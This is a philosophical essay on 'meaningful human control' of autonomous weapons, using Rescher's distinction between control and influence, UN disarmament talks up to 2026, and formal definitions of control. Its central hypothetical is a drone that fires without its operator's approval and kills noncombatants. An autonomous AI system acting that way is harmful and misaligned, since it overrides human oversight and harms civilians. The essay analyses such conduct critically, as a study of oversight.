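# Control and influence: Rescher's distinction and meaningful human control of autonomous systems

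## Meaningful human control: the demand and the systems it concerns

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that can act without waiting for a person's approval. Its advocates want a human to keep enough of the right kind of control over what the machine does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and is still used mainly about them. Nobody has settled how much control is enough or which kind is right, partly because "control" can mean either the power to determine what happens or the power to change how likely it is.

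Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, describes an imaginary case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A Reaper drone reports enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authorization to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without approval, and six noncombatants die.

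Trabucco does not state the drone's rule, but the natural reading is that a "no" would have stopped the attack and that silence did not. So the operator can cancel the attack if she decides in time. Suppose that operators in her position manage this in seven out of ten cases where the strike should not happen. Her presence then prevents most wrongful strikes, but she cannot be sure beforehand of preventing any particular one. Does she control the attack or only affect its odds? The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew this distinction in 1969, defining control as the power to definitely bring about or prevent an outcome and influence as the power to make it more or less likely. Trabucco does not use his terms, and most writers on meaningful human control do not appear to cite him.

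She herself complains that people would look only at the operator. Developers built the software, and a campaign planner authorized the drone to strike in remote areas. They made their decisions earlier and with far more time than the operator had. Considering them widens the question but doesn't remove it, because one can also ask whether the planner could have ruled out the six deaths or only made them unlikely.

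### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. The most common definition goes back to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not how it looks. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. An autonomous weapon compares sensor data with a target profile that people gave it beforehand, so the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

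Such weapons are not new. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, mentions the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area looking for targets, and a type of sea mine that releases a torpedo. Neither needs a human to approve the specific target. The paper also discusses Iron Dome and Aegis, defensive systems with considerable autonomy that armed forces had operated for some time without much protest.

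Diplomats and engineers often describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to attacking it. A human *in* the loop takes part in each decision, and the weapon does not proceed without her. A human *on* the loop supervises and can override the weapon, but it proceeds if she does nothing. With the human *off* the loop, nobody can guide or override the weapon after deployment. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) credits a typology of the human's command over the weapon to the campaigning organization Human Rights Watch. Trabucco's operator seems to be in the loop because the drone requests her permission, but she is actually on it because the drone proceeds without waiting for her answer. What matters most in her case is how long she has to override, and the labels don't capture this, since a supervisor is on the loop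 whether she has ten minutes or two seconds.

### Where the phrase came from

In 2010 a group of experts meeting in Berlin under the International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned about losing human control over weapons. The word "meaningful" came in 2013 from Article 36, a British non-governmental organization, in a commentary on UK policy on autonomous weapons. According to Trabucco, Article 36 asked for three things. First, the operator and the planners of an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting an object as a target, the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later developed these requirements into a fuller account of what human control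 requires.

Trabucco finds little in the list that is both new and useful. The law of armed conflict already requires the information. Requiring a positive action for each attack removes the speed that armies want from autonomy. Accountability comes after the event, and she thinks control is meaningful only if it affects how the system behaves. Her last point seems right, though a commander who expects to answer for an attack may well plan it more carefully.

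Article 36 called for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that people were dropping this qualification, so the phrase could also mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions, such as selecting targets. The difference matters for the drone because its makers may have excellent control over the model as a whole while the operator has very little over a particular strike.

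The phrase quickly reached the United Nations through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Article 36 prepared a briefing paper for delegates to the treaty's November 2013 meeting, and that year the member states agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. These took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). At the May 2014 meeting, many states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on the concept first.

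UNIDIR found the phrase intuitively appealing but recognized that people could read it very differently. "Meaningful" might refer to whether a human has enough time to intervene or call off an attack. Some people took control to mean that a human makes every critical decision, while others were satisfied with good design and reliable, predictable functioning, with no human in the loop for each attack. The operator's problem was therefore under discussion from the first year, and the phrase did not resolve it. At about the same time, the defense analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that many existing weapons that nobody objected to would fail one set of minimum standards that participants had proposed in May 2014.

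The United States used the word "judgment" instead of "control". Its 2012 directive, number 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that no single level of human judgment suits every context. It preferred "judgment" because an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends may have control over the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment. UNIDIR, however, had called "judgment" the more passive of the two words. Both have a point, since the button-presser has the power to stop an attack but does not use it well, and Trabucco's operator uses her judgment but has too little time for it to affect the outcome.

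### The talks as of December 2026

From 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) had the task of formulating elements of an international instrument, without prejudging whether it would bind states. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a draft that he revised between rounds. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, does not contain the word "meaningful". It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with Article 36's term "control".

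The draft then lists what states should do to ensure such control. They should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. States should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. People set nearly all of these limits before launch. The item on deactivation "in a timely manner" is closest to the operator's problem, but the draft joins it by "and/or" to mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation. A state could therefore apparently satisfy the item with a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it switches itself off.

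The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), supersedes that draft. Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. A UN transcript records the chair saying before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, the drone in Trabucco's case counts as autonomous even when its operator answers every request in time.

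In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that this wording clearly defines which systems it covers. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one component may spot a candidate target, another validate it and a third attack, and the components can change roles as circumstances change. Read literally, the wording might cover a sensor simply because it could supply data for such an attack. This makes it unclear what a human would have to control to meet the demand for human control.

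"Context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped, as "meaningful" was. A few days later, in den Bosch presented the report to the states and spoke of a requirement of control and human judgment, without either adjective, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye used the same words on 4 September, and added that it understands them to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said at the later meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control.

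The report disappointed campaigners, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) acknowledges that it affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final version lost its references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgment in particular. The loss of "predictability" and "reliability" may matter more than the loss of an adjective, because those words would have given states a starting point if they ever wanted to specify how likely a weapon must be to do what its users intend.

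The decision then passed to the treaty's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any one of the three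 could have blocked it, because the convention works by consensus.

### Beyond weapons, and a complaint about the word

Philosophers and engineers now also apply the phrase to self-driving cars, where a driver who must take over at a few seconds' notice is in much the same position as the drone operator. Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues applied it to surgical robots in 2019, and people writing about AI in general use it too. People in the weapons debate, in turn, draw on general AI regulation. At a side event during the September session in Geneva, whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", participants looked to the AI laws of the European Union and South Korea for ways to put "human judgment and control" into practice.

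Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, does not regret the retreat and blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock. Some take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think it is enough that an engineer wrote part of the targeting code years before. He also finds the word too passive, because an armed force could have the override, the chain of command and the checklist in good order without its users being under any steady obligation to use them. He proposes "mindful" human control, under which the user is attentive, aware of her own biases and tiredness, and decides by deliberate judgment. An interface might help by making her check other sources for civilians nearby before she can approve an attack.

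This is a good answer to the case of the button-presser, but a weaker one to the case of Trabucco's operator, who was deliberating when the drone fired. Holland Michel would presumably reply that nobody can rush a mindful act, so a weapon under mindful control would have to wait for her. But then the rule that the weapon must wait protects the people in the vehicle, because it gives her the power to prevent the attack. Her state of mind only affects how well she uses that power.

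So the meaning of "control" may matter more than the meaning of "meaningful", and there are four main views of it. The most demanding is that people have control only if they can ensure the outcome they want or prevent the one they don't. A more lenient view accepts that no one can guarantee outcomes in war or traffic, and counts a high enough probability as control. Others hold that limits set before deployment on targets, place and duration give people control even if nobody can intervene afterwards. Finally, some philosophers hold that a system is under human control when its behavior responds to the relevant human reasons, whether or not anyone is directly operating it.

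## How Rescher separates control from influence

Rescher (1969) analyzed the concept of control in a chapter of just under thirty pages in *Essays in Philosophical Analysis*. Most of the book collected work from the previous decade, but the analysis of control was new, as M. B. M. (1969) noted in a review of the same title.

Few people seem to have taken up the chapter. One exception is Jason Winning, whose dissertation in philosophy and cognitive science, *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (2019), calls it important but underappreciated and quotes it at length. Rescher's wording below comes from those quotations. Winning complains that very few people have tried to say what control is, even though philosophers use it to explain a great deal (what makes a movement an action, when an action is free, who is morally responsible) and engineers have a large theory of how to achieve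 it.

### The pipe with two valves

Rescher begins by distinguishing positive control, the power "to assure a desired result", from negative control, the power "to prevent an undesired result". A controller who has either power alone has full control. If several controllers have it only together, each has partial control.

His example is a reservoir that drains through a pipe with two shut-off valves, one after the other. Person A works one valve and person B works the other. Assuming that there is fluid in the reservoir and that both valves work, there are four possibilities:

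| A's valve | B's valve | Does fluid flow out? | Who could change this by moving one valve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | yes | A or B |
| open | shut | no | only B |
| shut | open | no | only A |
| shut | shut | no | nobody |

When A's valve is shut, nothing flows, whatever B does. So A can stop the flow alone and has full negative control over it. B has full negative control for the same reason. Control is "full" here if a person can exercise it without help, even if someone else has the same power.

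When A's valve is open, the fluid flows if and only if B's valve is also open. Neither A nor B can assure a flow alone, but together they can. They therefore have full positive control jointly, and each has partial positive control.

B lacks full positive control even in the second row of the table, where he could start the flow by opening his valve. He could do so only because A happens to have left hers open, and she could shut it again, so he can't assure the flow. If A never touches her valve, B might believe for years that he has full positive control.

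More generally, if one person can prevent a result, nobody else can assure it, because an assured result would have to happen even when the first person tried to prevent it. Two officers who must both turn a key before a missile launches are in the same position as A and B, since each can prevent the launch but cannot assure it.

Trabucco's drone operator can also block the drone's action, but the drone will act unless she stops it in time. If she were in the loop, it would not act until she authorized it.

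### Where control ends and influence begins

Rescher distinguishes partial control from the power to shift the odds, though both could easily pass for weak control. He calls the second *influence*, a name he admits to choosing "somewhat arbitrarily". Control, he writes, has a "condition of definiteness", meaning that the controller or controllers "can definitely make something happen or definitely preclude its happening". Taking vitamin pills may make a person less likely to catch a cold, but it does not give her control over catching colds, "not even incomplete control".

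Why does the person with the pills not have partial control, when A at her valve does? Some invented numbers help. Suppose that B leaves his valve open nine days in ten, without regard to what A does. By opening her valve, A then raises the probability of a flow from zero to 90%. Suppose that the pills raise the probability of a winter without colds from 50% to 60%. Looking only at these figures, one would say that both people shift the odds and that A shifts them further. The difference lies in where the remaining uncertainty comes from. In A's case it comes from B, and the two of them could agree to open both valves and so make the flow certain. Nobody exists with whom the pill-taker could make it certain that she stays well. So one can't tell from the odds alone whether a person has a share in control. (A share may not be worth much, of course. If B is A's enemy, she will never see a flow.)

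Rescher's other example is a "fixed" roulette wheel. The gambling house has control if it can select the number on which the wheel stops, and influence if it can only change the probabilities of the numbers without determining any specific result. On a fair wheel with 37 pockets, each number comes up 2.7% of the time, and a house that can only raise the probability of 17 to 20% has influence. A wheel with some pockets covered would be a mixed case, in which the house rules out certain numbers and leaves the rest to chance, much as planners do when they set limits on a mission.

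Influence can still be valuable. A gambler who knows that 17 comes up 20% of the time, and who bets one chip on it for fifty spins at the usual 35 to 1, needs to win only twice to end up ahead. She will fail to do so about once in 5,000 evenings. She cannot determine where the ball lands on any one spin, yet she can be nearly certain of leaving with a profit. Similarly, if the drone operator cancels seven in ten wrongful strikes, an armed force could predict quite well what share operators like her would stop over a year. Whether someone has control or influence therefore depends on which outcome is meant, such as a single event or a long-run average.

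### Control of what?

Rescher also says that control over a thing is always control over some *aspect* of it, such as its motion or its functioning. Even a driver who has a car under "full control" cannot make it go sideways or upwards. Rescher follows engineers in calling the aspect that a controller sets the "control parameter".

People often infer control over one aspect from control over another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who grows a great harvest to feed himself but stays hungry because he can't cook. With a weapon, a person may control whether it launches and the area in which it searches, but only influence what it hits. The phrase "human control of a weapon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the person controls, as Article 36 had done by naming individual attacks.

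In another of Rescher's cases, a person has all the necessary power but does not know how to use it. The navigator of a wartime aircraft is the only survivor on board and is frantically working the controls to find out what they do. Rescher says that the navigator "is in control of" the aircraft, because everything it does is a response to his settings. But he does not yet "have control over" it, because he can't use that control for his own purposes.

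Rescher uses these two phrases to mark a real difference, though ordinary English may not mark it as neatly. A thief facing a combination lock with a million settings can dial any of them, including the one that opens it, as easily as the owner can. In that sense both have the power to open the lock, but only the owner can open it when she wants to, because she knows which setting to dial.

### A formal version

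Stating the distinction formally makes it easier to see what it depends on. The following version is a reconstruction, not Rescher's own wording, and draws on how computer scientists define winning strategies in games.

Let a and b stand for acts that are available to a controller. Let O be an outcome, such as fluid flowing from the pipe. The *circumstances* are everything else that might make a difference to O, including what other people and machines do and how chance events turn out. Then:

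- A controller has *positive control* over O if there is an available act after which O happens in all possible circumstances.
- A controller has *negative control* over O if there is an available act after which O happens in no possible circumstances.
- A controller has *influence* over O if there are available acts a and b for which P(O|a) differs from P(O|b). Here P(O|a) is the probability of O if the controller does a.
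- A controller has *mere influence* over O if she has influence over it and neither positive nor negative control.

One can describe joint control by treating a group as a single controller whose acts are combinations of its members' acts. A member has partial control over O if the group can assure or preclude O and could not do so without her.

P(O|a) has to be the probability of O if the controller *does* a, not the probability an observer would assign to O on learning that she did a. If people who take vitamin pills also wash their hands more often, they may have fewer colds even though the pills do nothing. An observer could then predict who stays well from who takes the pills, although taking them has no influence on whether someone catches a cold.

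On these definitions, negative control over O is the same as positive control over O's not happening. A's power to prevent a flow is also her power to assure a dry pipe. Rescher's own wording distinguishes the two kinds by whether somebody wants the result or wants to avoid it. Without reference to these wants, they differ only in how one describes the outcome.

As they stand, the definitions give everybody positive control over the sunrise, because the sun will rise tomorrow whatever anybody does. In *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014), which builds on work by Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, control differs from ability partly because of this kind of problem. One might concede that an agent is able to bring about a tautology, a statement that is true in every case, but no one would say that the agent controls it. Chin and colleagues similarly require, in their definition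 of control, that a goal be "not a foregone conclusion". The definition of positive control over O therefore needs an extra clause requiring that some other available act leave it possible that O doesn't happen. The definition of negative control needs a corresponding clause requiring that some other available act leave it possible that O does happen.

By the stricter standard in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), perfect control of one variable through another requires that the controlled variable not vary for any other reason, and that the controller be able to produce every value that variable can take. A, at her valve, fails both conditions, because the flow depends on B when her valve is open, and she can't produce a flow by herself. Rescher still credits her with full negative control, which seems the more useful verdict here. Somebody who has only a stop button that always works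 lacks perfect control of the machine, but she can prevent whatever it would have done next.

"Influence" also has a different meaning in that paper, where it is a measure of how controllable something is. The measure rises as the unexplained variation shrinks, so influence gradually becomes control. Rescher instead draws a line between the two, and by his distinction a wheel that stops on 17 in 99% of spins is still influenced rather than controlled.

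### Probability 1 and "whatever happens"

An outcome can have probability 1 without happening in all possible circumstances, so defining positive control as an act after which O has probability 1 would be simpler but not quite equivalent. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives the example of a sender who repeats a message until it arrives, over a network that loses each message with a fixed probability p. The probability that the first k attempts all fail is pᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. If the network loses half of all messages, ten attempts all fail once in 1,024 times, and twenty attempts less than once in a million. A sender who never gives up therefore succeeds with probability 1, but her success isn't guaranteed in all possible circumstances, because an endless series of losses remains possible.

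Computer scientists have separate names for the two cases. In *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015), whatever strategy the opponent uses, a player's strategy *surely* wins if every outcome it allows is winning, and *almost surely* wins if the probability of winning is 1. Rescher's "definitely" could mean either "surely" or "almost surely".

The distinction between sure winning and winning with probability 1 matters because the probability is 1 only under assumptions that can fail in ordinary ways, not because anybody needs to worry about an endless run of bad luck. One assumption is that messages are lost by chance at a fixed rate. If an enemy is jamming the link, the sender may never get through. Sure winning is stricter because it requires success even if an opponent chooses which messages are lost. The sender also needs unlimited time. If she has time for only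 three attempts on a link that loses half of all messages, her probability of success falls from 1 to 87.5%. A drone operator with a few seconds to send a cancellation over a bad radio link is similarly limited, and on the definitions above she has mere influence over the attack even if she decides at once.

But "whatever happens" can't be quite literal either. A's valve could jam, or the pipe could burst above it. If such possibilities count, A doesn't control the flow, and hardly anyone controls anything. The table worked only on the assumption that the equipment was sound.

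It is also a mistake to leave too little open. Winning quotes Donald MacKay, an early writer on cybernetics, who says that it makes sense to speak of a switch as having two possible states only if we leave out some of the details. Given the switch's complete history and all the forces acting on it, only one state is possible. If we describe a situation that fully, nobody has alternatives to choose between, and the notion of control does not apply.

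The range of possible circumstances has to lie somewhere between these extremes, but the definitions don't specify where. An engineer who certifies an emergency stop will probably include power cuts and leave out meteorite strikes. Two people could accept Rescher's definition of control and still disagree about whether a given operator has it, because only one of them counts enemy jamming as a possible circumstance, which would be the more reasonable position in a war.

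The word "available" is also ambiguous. The navigator could perform the act that would level the aircraft, but he doesn't know which act it is. If an act is available whenever a person is physically able to perform it, he has positive control over leveling the aircraft. If the person must also know which act to perform, the navigator lacks positive control until he learns how the controls work. The stricter reading fits what Rescher means by having control *over* something.

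The drone operator is in a similar position. Refusing takes only a moment, so she could definitely prevent every attack by reflexively refusing every request. She therefore has negative control over whether the drone attacks. But she can't make sure that the wrongful attacks are stopped and the others go ahead, because she has to work out which are wrongful, and in three cases out of ten she doesn't do so before the drone fires. She has mere influence over that outcome. An armed force that gives her the post presumably wants her to tell wrongful attacks from the others, since it could prevent all attacks by leaving the drone on the ground.

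### Winning's reading, and his objection to "desired"

Besides "definitely" and "assure", Rescher speaks of affecting something "decisively" and of a "desired" result. Winning takes these words to suggest that control is influence above a threshold. On this reading, a person has control if her influence is strong enough that someone who cares about the outcome can justifiably have a certain level of confidence.

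The reading explains why people may ignore the bursting pipe, since they can be confident enough without ruling it out. But if enough influence amounts to control, a house that keeps increasing the bias of its wheel will at some point control the number. That point will differ from person to person, because a gambler might settle for 99% but somebody whose life depended on the number would not. This is hard to reconcile with Rescher's remarks about the wheel. He says that a house that merely changes the probabilities has influence, and he names no degree of bias at which that stops being true. The reading fits better with accounts in which control itself comes in degrees, such as the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's. It is doubtful as an interpretation of Rescher, and Winning himself offers it only as something the terminology suggests.

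Winning's own account of control doesn't require anyone to desire the outcome. Biologists speak of control in cells and even in single molecules, and parts of the human nervous system exercise control far below the level of conscious goals. None of these has desires, so Rescher's word "desired" is too anthropomorphic for a general theory. Winning also rejects replacing desires with proper functions, so that a thing controls another when it has the influence it is supposed to have. His reasons are that a part can perform its function by influencing something without controlling it, and that some control in biology isn't the function of anything.

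Winning suggests that the connection between control and desire seems natural because people tend to notice control where it might be useful to them. He again quotes MacKay, who thought that "A controls B" basically means that if we could control A, we could control B. Winning treats this as a fact about what interests people, not as a condition for control.

Winning keeps Rescher's idea of *selection*, which he takes from the roulette wheel example. In response to some input, a controller picks one of several distinct alternatives and thereby rejects the others. All the alternatives must be settings of the same control parameter. A flipped coin lands on one of two sides but selects nothing, because its result doesn't depend on an input in any regular way. Winning then defines control as influencing the right aspects of a thing, or being disposed to, at the right times, by the right means,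 in the right ways and to the right extent. An outside observer may set the standard for what is "right", or the controlling system may have its own standard, in the modest sense that it sorts inputs into categories and matches each category to an output.

Winning counts a light switch as a controller in its own right, since its "on" position corresponds to the light's being on. He does not count the Watt governor, a spinning device that steadies the speed of a steam engine, although it is a standard example of automatic control. It responds continuously and has no categories of its own, so he calls it a mere regulator and says that the person who uses it does the controlling. He acknowledges that his use of "controller" departs from ordinary usage.

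Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, a 2021 conference paper, gives another argument for excluding desires. A biologist may say that a feedback system's "goal" is the value it maintains, but she can explain how the system works without that word, by describing its tendency to return to the value as a plain causal disposition. This works for controllers with a fixed relation between input and output, but not for a supposed controller that does whatever is appropriate *because* it is appropriate, since that description doesn't explain how it manages to do so.

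Winning's objection to "desired" is convincing for cells and molecules, and the formal version above doesn't need desires either. But desires matter when the question is about *human* control, because the people who demand it want certain results and fear others. Trabucco's drone would probably qualify as a controller on Winning's definition, since it sorts the operator's responses into "yes", "no" and silence, and matches each to firing or holding fire. A description of this process needn't mention anyone's wishes, but without them it leaves out why people were worried about the drone.

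Winning's use of the idea of selection also has a weak spot. He discusses the philosopher Lauren Ross's account of control, which is meant to explain why doctors single out one factor as "the" cause of a disease. On her definition, a factor has causal control over a disease if changing the factor would change whether the disease occurs *or* the probability distribution of its occurring. Winning finds this largely compatible with his own view and says that such a factor selects the disease and does not merely influence it, since a disease is either present or absent. But a cold is also either present or absent, and Rescher's vitamin pills change its probability. The pills would therefore meet Ross's definition, even though Rescher uses them as an example of something that gives a person no control at all. Possible results can be distinct without anybody being able to determine which of them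 occurs, just as the house can't choose among the 37 results of the biased roulette wheel.

### Degree of control and effectiveness

Winning is more helpful on what people mean by having more or less control. They may mean the *degree* of control, which depends mainly on the controller's situation, such as whether there is a second valve on the pipe and who works it. Or they may mean its *effectiveness*, which depends on how finely the controller can tell situations apart and choose between responses, and on how quickly and accurately she adjusts.

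His example is a person who drives to a pub, has several drinks and drives home. The car is in the same condition as before and nobody else is trying to steer, so her degree of control over the car is the same on both trips, but her control is less effective on the way home. Winning treats the lone navigator similarly, as having a high degree of control but very little effectiveness. Rescher would say that the navigator doesn't yet have control over the aircraft, so what Winning classes as poor control is for Rescher a lack of control in one sense of the word. Winning distinguishes both from malfunction, which requires that the controller have a job in some larger system and fail at it.

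The separation works well for control over the car but is harder to maintain for control over what happens on the road. Suppose the drinks add half a second to the driver's reaction time. At 50 kilometers an hour, the car travels about seven meters in that time. If a child steps into the road just far enough ahead that the driver could have stopped when sober, the driver will now brake too late. The brakes and steering respond to the driver exactly as they did before, but she can no longer prevent this collision by braking. Her loss of effectiveness has become a loss of negative control over the collision, an outcome that matters much more than the angle of the wheels.

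It is not even clear which of the two the drone operator lacked. If an alert, well-trained person could have judged the vehicle correctly within fifteen seconds, her control was ineffective, and better training or a better screen might fix that. If nobody could have, the fault lay in the situation that the drone's designers and the campaign planner had put her in, and no training would have given her the power to tell wrongful strikes from the others.

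## The view that people must be able to assure or prevent the outcome

On the strictest view, a machine is under meaningful human control only if one person, or several together, can assure or prevent the outcome that matters. This is Rescher's standard for control, though nobody seems to have defended it under his name.

### Who has applied Rescher's distinction

Winning, who seems to be the only one to discuss Rescher at length, writes about agency in general, not about who should control a weapon or a car. People who write about human control of AI draw on other sources. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a Delft dissertation on meaningful control of AI systems, remarks that philosophers seldom discuss control by itself. His introduction draws on *Catch-22*, cybernetics and the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, but not on Rescher. Nyholm (2022), in *A new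 control problem?*, sets out what control consists of without citing Rescher. Chin and colleagues don't mention him either in their review of what soldiers, managers, psychologists and engineers have meant by "control".

This discussion applies Rescher's terms to people who did not use them, some of whom use the same words differently. Kuilman describes control as a capacity to influence things and other people according to one's liking, which is close to what Rescher calls influence rather than control. But one of Kuilman's examples fits Rescher's distinction. A driving instructor lets a learner steer and can correct her if she does something wild, but she might make a sharp turn before he has time to intervene. In Rescher's terms, the instructor then has no negative control over that turn, even if he could have prevented many others.

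For Nyholm, control comes in degrees along several dimensions, including whether a thing behaves as one wishes, whether one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely one can steer it, and whether one can change or stop it. A person who has all of these in full, in a wide range of circumstances, has the maximum amount of control. A defender of the strict view would object to treating them all as dimensions of control, since someone who perfectly understands and monitors a runaway train has no control over it if she can't stop it.

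### The case for the strict view

Suppose an armed force gives its drone operators a better screen, which cuts the share of mistaken targets that the drones attack from 10% to 1%. Out of 1,000 vehicles that the drones wrongly pick out, they now strike ten instead of a hundred. This is a large improvement, but the operator also tried to save the people in those ten vehicles, and they died because of glare on a lens or a quirk in the software. Whether they died depended on the machine or on chance, not on anyone's decision.

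The new screen largely meets the objection that autonomous weapons kill too many of the wrong people. The strict view appeals mainly to people who object instead that a person must decide on each killing. The screen makes killings without such a decision rarer but does not eliminate them.

This view also makes responsibility easier to assign. If an operator could definitely have prevented an attack, one can ask her why she didn't. If she could only change the odds, she may truthfully answer that she did everything she could and the attack happened anyway.

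Artillery poses a problem for this argument. Shells scatter, so chance partly determines which soldiers in the target area die, yet few people would say that a gunner has lost control of her gun. The natural reply is that she could have held her fire and that she accepted whatever her shells might do within the area. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon could also have chosen not to launch it, and so has full negative control over everything it does.

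The strict view therefore excludes very little until somebody says which outcome people must be able to settle. If it is the launch, every weapon that waits for a human launch order passes. If it is the death of a particular person, artillery fails too. Article 36's choice, the individual attack, lies between the two and is probably the most defensible. (Even there, one can object that nobody is ever certain of stopping an attack, which is where the more lenient view begins.)

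### What the main proposals ask for

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for that year's expert meeting in Geneva, start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise implies that substantive control requires more than negative control, since she could prevent every attack by not pressing the button. Like Rescher's navigator, she lacks the knowledge that would let her use her power for her own purposes.

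From these premises they derive four elements of human control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she seeks, the technology and the context.
- A human acts in time to start the process, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

For weapons they add that a machine may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

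Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the University of Naples, argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that different weapons need different levels of control, but that humans must always keep three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the human helps to prevent the weapon from making indiscriminate attacks. As an "accountability attractor", she ensures that somebody can be held legally responsible for a crime. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that only moral agents take decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. Since nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave, they would apply the stricter levels of control by default and let states relax them only for exceptions listed in an international agreement.

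Neither proposal classifies its demands by Rescher's scheme, but one can do it for them:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable, transparent technology | influence, approaching positive control |
| Accurate information | no power in itself, but the knowledge to use one |
| A human starts the process | negative control over whether it begins |
| Potential for timely intervention | negative control over whether it continues, if a human can intervene |
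| A new human order for each attack | negative control over each attack |
| Accountability | influence |
| Fail-safe actor | influence as worded, negative control in spirit |
| Accountability attractor | no power in itself, but usually presupposes one |
| Moral agency enactor | at least negative control over each attack |

Predictability comes closest to positive control. If a commander knows exactly what a weapon will do in a certain place, she can assure that result by launching it there. But Roff and Moyes ask only for *sufficient* predictability and concede that it may be hard to specify how much is sufficient. They also point out that predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon. A commander's ability to predict the result will probably fall as the area gets larger, the environment more complex and the mission longer.

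The demand for timely intervention is weaker than a demand for a human veto. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A circuit that aborts an attack within a picosecond might save everyone in the vehicle, but it would not give the operator a veto, because she would find out about the attack only when it was over.

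Requiring a new order for each attack is much stronger. Roff and Moyes base this requirement on the law of armed conflict, which places duties of precaution on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They conclude that a general's orders for a whole campaign cannot replace a human decision at the tactical level. The weak point is the word "attack", because one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has settled how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. Suppose that a commander orders an attack on twenty trucks scattered along a valley. She could have prevented the whole attack by not giving the order. But once the weapon has hit the thirteenth truck, she controls what happens to the fourteenth only if she can still call the weapon off. A state that wanted to satisfy the rule with few orders would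 define attacks broadly, and Roff and Moyes want the demand for human control to counteract this.

Amoroso and Tamburrini require their fail-safe actor only to *contribute* to preventing indiscriminate attacks. An operator who cancels seven in ten wrongful strikes meets the literal requirement, but the term "fail-safe" implies greater reliability than that.

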